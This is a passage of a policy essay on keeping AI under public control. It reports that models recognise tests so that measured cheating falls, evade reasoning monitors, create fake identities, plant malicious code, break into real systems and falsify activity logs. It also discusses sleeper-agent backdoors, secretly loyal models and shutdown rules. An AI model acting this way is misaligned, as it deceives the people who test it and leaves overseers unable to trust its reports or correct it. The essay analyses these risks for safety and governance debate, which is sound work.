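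The cancellation is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release even when the company has something to lose. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI lost a product it could have shown at its developer conference the next day. But OpenAI wrote the tests, set the pass mark and made the decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for the cancellation but argues that governments should decide whether such models are safe enough to release, since competitors might not show the same restraint.

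OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. This matters because a model can do harm inside a company before anyone considers selling it. The public would still need to know how often the evaluation blocks a model and whether anyone can overrule it.

OpenAI said it would develop later models from the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An outsider who sees a later model score better on a test can't tell whether the developer fixed the behaviour or trained the model to do well on that kind of test.

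### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised when they were being tested in a laboratory, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and cut pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests tend to have telltale features, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to steal.

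Suppose an agent cheats on 20% of its ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 2% (0.1 × 20%). If its successor recognises 99%, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, even though the successor still cheats on 20% of ordinary tasks.

This makes GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating hard to interpret. According to its system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with it, the model showed more signs than before of knowing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. No evidence shows that test awareness or evasion explains the low rate, but the rate alone can't rule that out.

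Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. When the AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers, argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and planted malicious code. It often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, so it might have treated the attacks as harmless. Jackson reports a reply from Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for such tests, that the model was uncertain whether it was in a simulation and also attacked targets it had said were real. That is a good reason for concern, since a careful agent that was unsure would hold back.

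Reading records of what agents did is a useful supplement to tests, but serious failures can be so rare that a small sample may miss them. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into the live systems of real organisations. An auditor who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding even one. Auditors therefore need access to all the records, as well as software to search them. The agents must not write the records themselves, because some agents in OpenAI's 2026 tests falsified their activity logs.

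### Changes made by insiders

People inside a company can also redirect a model without permission. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An executive at xAI said that an employee had made the change without asking. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. The company promised to publish the instructions, require a review of every change, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

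Users noticed these changes because the results were strange. A change that made Grok slightly more favorable to one politician might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing a model's instructions helps, but it doesn't reveal what the model learned in training. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison showed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its instructions didn't call for this. xAI explained that when the model was asked for its own view, it looked for what xAI or Musk had said.

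*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much more dangerous case. Anyone who wanted to seize power has always needed help from many people who might refuse, such as soldiers and officials. AI systems could replace some of those people. An executive, or an engineer with enough access, might train a model to be secretly loyal to one person but to follow its published specification in every test. If companies used that model to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Governments and armed forces might then adopt several generations of systems that all served the same person.

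Nobody has shown that a model in use today has such a loyalty, and it would be difficult to create one that stayed hidden until the right moment. But parts of the argument have experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, though the trigger was much simpler than a judgement about when to help a coup. Davidson and colleagues also expect the danger to grow as AI does more of the work of building AI, because fewer employees would be able to notice a hidden loyalty.

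Checking the training data is not enough to rule out tampering. In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, October 2026). Auditors do better when they can examine the model as well. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only question the model as an ordinary customer could, failed.

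### What outsiders would need to see

A public spread across a country can't watch a developer's staff, but it could rely on five things to check whether the staff kept to the $50 limit. State laws now require some of these. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

| What the public would need | What the law requires | What the law leaves out |
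|---|---|---|
| The rules the model should follow | Large developers must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks | The model's specification and its standing instructions |
| A log of changes | California requires developers to publish and justify major changes to those frameworks within 30 days | Changes to the specification, instructions or training |
| Independent audits | Illinois requires them every year from 2028 | Checks that the model follows its whole specification |
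| A record of who may instruct or alter the model | Nothing | All of it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California protects staff responsible for managing serious safety risks | Other staff, and broken promises that endanger nobody |

The audits are the most important advance. No other state had required them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). But an auditor who checks a developer against its catastrophic-risk framework could pass one that had quietly raised the spending limit to $500. Developers don't have to publish the specification, though one that publishes it and knowingly ignores it might be held responsible for misleading its customers.

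Large developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts New York's maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. Jackson criticises OpenAI for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. California's definition of an incident might not include a case like that, because it mainly covers deaths, injuries and sharp increases in catastrophic risk.

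Legislators could achieve more by requiring developers to publish and follow a specification than by writing their own detailed rules for models. Rhodes and Singer's AI judges classified 68% of the rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents as ones a model could obey or break in a single response, compared with 25% of the rules in financial-conduct regulations. Regulations mostly tell companies what to do, so an auditor can't test a model against them directly.

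Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of agents to record who may instruct the model. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and a date on which it stops unless somebody renews it. The register could also list who may change a model's weights or standing instructions, and two people could be required to approve each change. Details that would help an attacker could stay confidential, as long as the auditors could see them.

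### Whom should the model obey?

Even if a developer keeps its promise to the panel, others may give the agent instructions that conflict with that promise. The business deploying the agent might want a $500 limit and the user a $20 one. The three published sets of rules resolve such conflicts differently.

| Document | Whose instructions come first | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Usually Anthropic's, then the operator's, then the user's, but not in every case | Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic |
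| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's, then the operator's, then the user's | Neither operators nor users can override the highest rules |
| Microsoft's draft code (September 2026) | Human control comes before finishing the task | Models may not resist shutdown, expand their own scope, adopt new goals or hide their reasoning |

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement, while OpenAI assigns each rule a level of authority, which makes it easier to predict how the model will resolve conflicts between rules. Both companies let a business restrict what its users can do with the model, but neither lets the business use the model against those users. For instance, Anthropic's constitution says Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

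Microsoft's draft code of conduct focuses on keeping models under human control and is meant to guide their development from 2027. It runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, warns businesses that the code covers only Microsoft's own models, not the others the company hosts. A customer who chose another developer's model from Microsoft's catalogue would get that developer's rules instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the ban on resisting shutdown the right rule for the machine, but point out that it leaves open who decides to shut it down.

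Shareholders and the general public have no place of their own in these orders of authority, and a government normally acts through the law or the developer. This is mostly sensible, because a model can't verify a message that the owners have voted or that a minister has issued an order, and a model that obeyed any official would serve a dictator as readily as an elected government. A public decision should therefore reach the model through the people who train it, as one of the rules that operators can't override. The $50 limit would then be a maximum, which a user could lower to $20 but an operator could not raise to $500.

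This leaves the developer at the top, so a model that always obeyed its developer would also obey a developer that broke its promise. Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse to help with a coup even if the head of the company asks. But a model allowed to judge whether its orders are legitimate might also refuse a lawful decision by the public. Anthropic's constitution deals with this by separating refusal from resistance. Claude may decline to take part in something it thinks seriously wrong, but it may not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or prevent them from retraining it.

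That is probably the best rule available. If the model wrongly refuses, the public loses some time while the developer retrains it. But an executive planning a coup could also order the retraining, so the rule protects the public only if other people would learn of the order and could stop it.

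## Keeping people in charge as AI takes over more decisions

AI could take over the work that gives ordinary people influence over their society, just as it could replace the people who might refuse to help with a coup. Even if people met all four conditions for steering an AI and kept their shares and votes for decades, those shares and votes might have less and less effect.

### Institutions that need people

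Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence this way without any AI seizing power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
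3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because companies can use money to change laws, and laws affect who makes money.
6. If all the systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

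The second step matters most, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society that could do without people. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because the shopper earns wages to spend. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century. A state needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to build schools. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideas have needed human followers, so movements that ruined their members tended to die out. AI systems that write for one another could keep such ideas going without human followers.

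People could lose control of decisions to AI without anyone planning it. A company that checks every AI decision by hand may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI in its army may fall behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues suggest countermeasures such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect companies to try harder to evade them as the profits from doing so grow. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

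### The warning from oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, based on countries that depend on natural resources. A government that taxes its citizens' work gains when they are educated and healthy, but one that sells oil can fund itself without their work, so it has less reason to invest in their education and health. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and people still have to extract it.

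Such states can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had kept the same autocrat for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog found that credible threats of revolt had pushed rulers like Oman's to share the money. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones. They add that a ruler who shares out of fear can stop once the fear has passed.

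Norway escaped the problem in a different way, because it was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

Oil states are an imperfect guide to AI, because many had weak institutions before they found oil, and because one state company often controls a country's oil, while several competing companies sell advanced AI. But Norway's history supports the conclusion that a public should build the institutions that will control AI wealth before most of that wealth arrives. Drago and Laine also suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75%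 of Saudi Arabia's. As Norway shows, a government that gets a large share of its revenue from companies or oil doesn't necessarily neglect its citizens, but it could do so with less risk to its revenue.

### Shareholders with nothing to withhold

Suppose citizens own half of every AI company through a public fund and live on the dividend, while AI does nearly all the work. They have a valid legal claim, but neither the companies nor the state needs anything from them.

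Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible "relative disempowerment" in which people's incomes rise while their share of economic decisions shrinks. American consumers now account for about 70% of spending in the economy. If their spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, their share would fall to 14% (0.7 × 2 ÷ 10). Companies would then earn most of their money by selling to other companies, for example by building data centres, and would have less reason to respond to what households want.

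Living on public payments also makes people depend on the government, whereas a government funded by income tax depends on them to be productive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can therefore create a political problem while solving an economic one. A government could threaten to cut payments to a region that voted against it, and the region's residents would have no wages to fall back on.

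The public would then depend on whatever could still enforce its claims.

| Means of enforcement | Why it works now | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Officials and police carry out judgments | Automated agencies might obey the government instead |
| Elections | Officials and soldiers stop obeying a defeated government | Automated forces might go on obeying it |
| Strikes and boycotts | Companies need workers and customers | Companies may need neither |
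| Permits, land and electricity | Public bodies can refuse them to a data centre | Companies can move abroad, or lobby to change the law |
| Keys to the chips | The chips stop without the keyholders' approval | Companies could use chips without locks |

As automation spreads, strikes lose their force first. Permits and keys should remain effective for longer, because even a fully automated company needs somewhere to put its machines. The power of courts and elections depends on whom the AI systems in police forces and armies obey, so a public should be much slower to automate police forces and armies than businesses such as bakeries.

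### Loyal AIs and old rights

Owners could also use AIs to defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and keep up with automated competitors, and Drago and Laine want AI that answers directly to individual users. This would solve some old problems, such as the one faced by the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders, who had no practical way to combine their votes. A million delegates could read a company's proposals, agree on a board candidate and vote, all in one afternoon.

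But a delegate can bargain only with what its owner has. If a company needs nothing from a citizen, even a brilliant negotiator can't get her much more than her shares and vote already do. The company may also be the one that trains and runs her delegate. If the citizen can't follow the negotiations, she can't tell whether the delegate served her well. And separately owned AIs may still compete until they reach a result that all their owners dislike, as the farmers' AIs did. Delegates would help most if people used them to obtain stronger rules soon, while people still have work and votes to bargain with.

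Another reason for optimism is that property and voting rights have outlasted earlier upheavals. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes and rarely dare to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that people can keep their influence without being economically useful. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and would object if the government stopped paying. If nobody worked, people would lose that protection.

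People can also keep a right but lose the influence that came with it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2025) on the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The landowners still had their land, but the new wealth came from factories. The public's fund could have the same problem. If it owned half of today's AI companies, and newer companies later made up nine-tenths of the industry, it would own only 5% of the industry. To prevent this, the fund would need an automatic right to a stake in new companies as they grew.

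### Does alignment have to fail?

The argument seems to assume that alignment fails somewhere. If every AI did what its owner intended, and an owner wanted to keep her influence, her AI would presumably warn her that she was losing it and help her keep it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI follows its instructions, because many of those instructions come from companies and governments under competitive pressure. Their argument is convincing about the public losing influence, but less so about humanity as a whole. The public would lose influence if AIs faithfully served somebody else, but for every human to lose it, AIs would have to fail even the people who run those institutions, or competition would have to trap those people too. OpenAI has accepted part of the argument. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence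 to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, disputes how quickly AI will displace people. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience in October that people who expect AI to displace humanity would, five or ten years ago, have predicted far more unemployment from systems as capable as today's. He is probably right, and slower displacement gives people more time to act, but it doesn't show that they would keep their influence once AI had replaced most of them. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, and that much of liberal political thought might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete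 human ones.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point in gradual scenarios, the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. People may well interrupt it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Such opposition works only while officials still answer to voters, which is another reason to act early.

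### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should deliberately give up some of their power. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They reasoned that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than people can, more people will die if humans stay in control. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, which people should use if they prove safer than human drivers.

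Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described an economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they made those decisions less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

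Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he compared the idea to old arguments for autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Amodei opposed handing over governance but had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his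 earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

Amodei and Altman both called handing society's direction over to AI a "terrible idea", so the executives' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. The essayist Scott Alexander gave the clearest defence of a handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure that such an AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented.

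Alexander's condition is far stricter than anything current tests can establish, because models can recognise when someone is testing them. An AI that did meet it would presumably give power back if people asked, so they could lend it power for ten years at a time and lose very little. Handing over power permanently would have a large advantage only if people were likely to take it back by mistake, and handing it permanently to the wrong AI would be a much worse mistake.

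On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the company didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't.

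OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity doesn't measure how much power people have given a model, and even a fairly weak AI can run a government department if officials let it. Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures of delegation, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

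### Tasks and ends

Someone who tells a self-driving car to take her to the station has delegated a task, but if the car decides where she should go, she has given up the choice of ends. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish lower-level goals, such as choosing a route, from the higher-level goals they serve. People can lose control of the lower-level goals and still control what matters to them, provided they can keep setting and changing the higher-level ones.

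Many tasks involve a choice of ends that is easy to miss. Suppose a hospital lets an AI decide who gets its last two intensive-care beds. One patient, aged 30, needs the equipment from both beds and would live another 50 years if treated. Two patients aged 75 need one bed each and would each live another 10 years. The AI would treat the two older patients if told to save the most lives, but the younger one if told to save the most years of life. Better medical predictions can't settle which instruction is right, so the safest arrangement is for people to choose the instruction and for the AI to make the predictions.

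| Task | The choice of ends inside it | Who could make that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | How much risk to pedestrians a faster journey is worth | Legislators |
| Designing a cancer drug | Which side effects are worth a longer life | Patients and regulators |
| Writing software | Whom the program should serve, and what it may record | Its owners, within the law |
| Distributing income | What people deserve | Voters |

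Amodei's three examples are mostly tasks, but the economy described in his 2024 essay would let AI choose ends, even if it based them on human values. His proposed limit on AI that builds AI too autonomously is also sensible, because whoever trains the next model shapes its goals. An AI that trained it unsupervised would be choosing ends for every later user.

People can also let AI take over the choice of ends gradually. A town council might let an AI schedule road repairs, then forecast which roads will need them, then draft the whole budget. Five years later, the councillors receive a 900-page budget that none of them can check and approve it in an hour, though they never voted to let an AI set the town's priorities. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science, which would leave them without the knowledge to make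 decisions that are still legally theirs.

### Powers that expire

A group can guard against this by giving every delegated power an expiry date. The US Constitution does this for the army, which Congress can't fund for more than two years at a time. An expiry date changes what happens when the group doesn't act. Suppose a 100-member legislature needs 51 votes to do anything, and 48 members want to keep an AI in charge of tax inspections, 40 want to remove it and 12 can't decide. Neither side has 51 votes, so the AI stays if its authority continues until repealed, but people take over if its authority ends unless renewed.

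Expiry dates do little good if renewal becomes routine. In 2001 Congress put a time limit on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects governments to make much of their AI policy during overlapping emergencies, when legislators have little time to plan how to end the powers they grant. Before each re-vote, independent auditors should therefore report on what the AI did and what it would take to replace it. The AI under review should not write that report, and its operator should not choose the date.

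A vote to take back a power is also useless if people can no longer exercise the power. Suppose an electricity company has 500 people who can run its grid by hand and needs 150 to do so safely. After an AI takes over, 8% of them leave each year and the company trains no replacements.

| Years after the handover | People who can still run the grid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 5 | 330 |
| 10 | 217 |
| 15 | 143 |

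The public could safely vote to remove the AI after ten years, but not after fifteen. To keep removal safe, the company would have to keep training people to run the grid and regularly run it without the AI. This costs money every year and may never be needed, so a company under competitive pressure will probably do it only if the law requires it.

Some decisions should not be delegated to an AI, even for a limited time. These should include who may vote, when the government may use force against citizens, what goals the next model will have, and whether to extend the AI's authority. An AI could advise on all of them, but a person who answers to the public should have to make and defend each one.

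### Who holds the switch

Speed and legitimacy pull the right to shut an AI down in opposite directions. An engineer on duty can stop a system within minutes but has no authority to decide whether a country should do without it. Voters have the authority but need weeks. The obvious solution is to divide the right:

- A duty officer may pause the system for three days, and must publish the reason.
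- An independent regulator may extend the pause to 60 days.
- Only the legislature or a public vote may end the system's use permanently.

Anyone with the right to switch an AI off can also threaten to do so. A government might pause citizens' AI delegates a week before an election and call it a safety measure, so a court should be able to lift a pause quickly. The people who hold the right to switch an AI off should also not depend on its owner for their pay. A public that lives on dividends from the AI's profits would find it easier to switch the AI off if it had a reserve large enough to cover a year of payments.

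### Rules that outlive the people who made them

Expiry dates and shutdown rights protect people only if the next government can't easily abolish them, which is a reason to put them in a constitution that is hard to change. But the difficulty of amending it would hinder a later majority with a good reason for change as well as a would-be dictator. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the 13 least populous, with about 4% of the population, can block one.

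AI could make this problem worse. Constitutions change partly because new judges read old words differently and officials stop enforcing widely disliked rules. An AI that enforced a constitution exactly as its drafters understood it, and trained its successors to do the same, could preserve their mistakes indefinitely. If people had locked in the rules of 1900 this way, women in most countries would still be unable to vote.

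Delay is often a better protection than a very high voting threshold. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by a simple majority, but normally has to vote twice, with a general election in between. Under a similar rule, a party that won power during a panic would have to win again before it could abolish the right to shut an AI down, while a lasting majority could still do so within a few years. A group could also make it harder to give AI more power than to take power back, for example by requiring two votes to extend an AI's authority and one to reduce it. A faction could then more easily remove an AI that was doing valuable work, such as auditing the government, but people can usually restore a useful system and may not be able to remove one that has learned to resist.

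No voting rule gives a say to people who haven't been born, although they will live longest with whatever today's voters make permanent. Today's voters can also spend what later generations would have inherited. If a public fund would be worth $7 trillion, as Senator Sanders estimates, today's Americans could sell the fund, pay themselves about $20,600 each and leave nothing for anyone born afterwards.

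Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. James Madison replied that this would leave property and government too uncertain, and that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones build. Both had a point. Reopening every rule about AI at once would give an ambitious faction its best opportunity, but a society could review a few rules each year and still reach all of them within a generation.

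Someone could also speak for future people. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions but can't overturn them. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and they chose harder and longer-term projects than residents who spoke for the present. Neither method can establish what future people will want. That uncertainty is a good reason to leave them able to choose, even if that leaves people alive now somewhat worse off. It is also a good reason to require far more agreement for a decision they could never undo, such as giving an AI permanent authority over its own successors.
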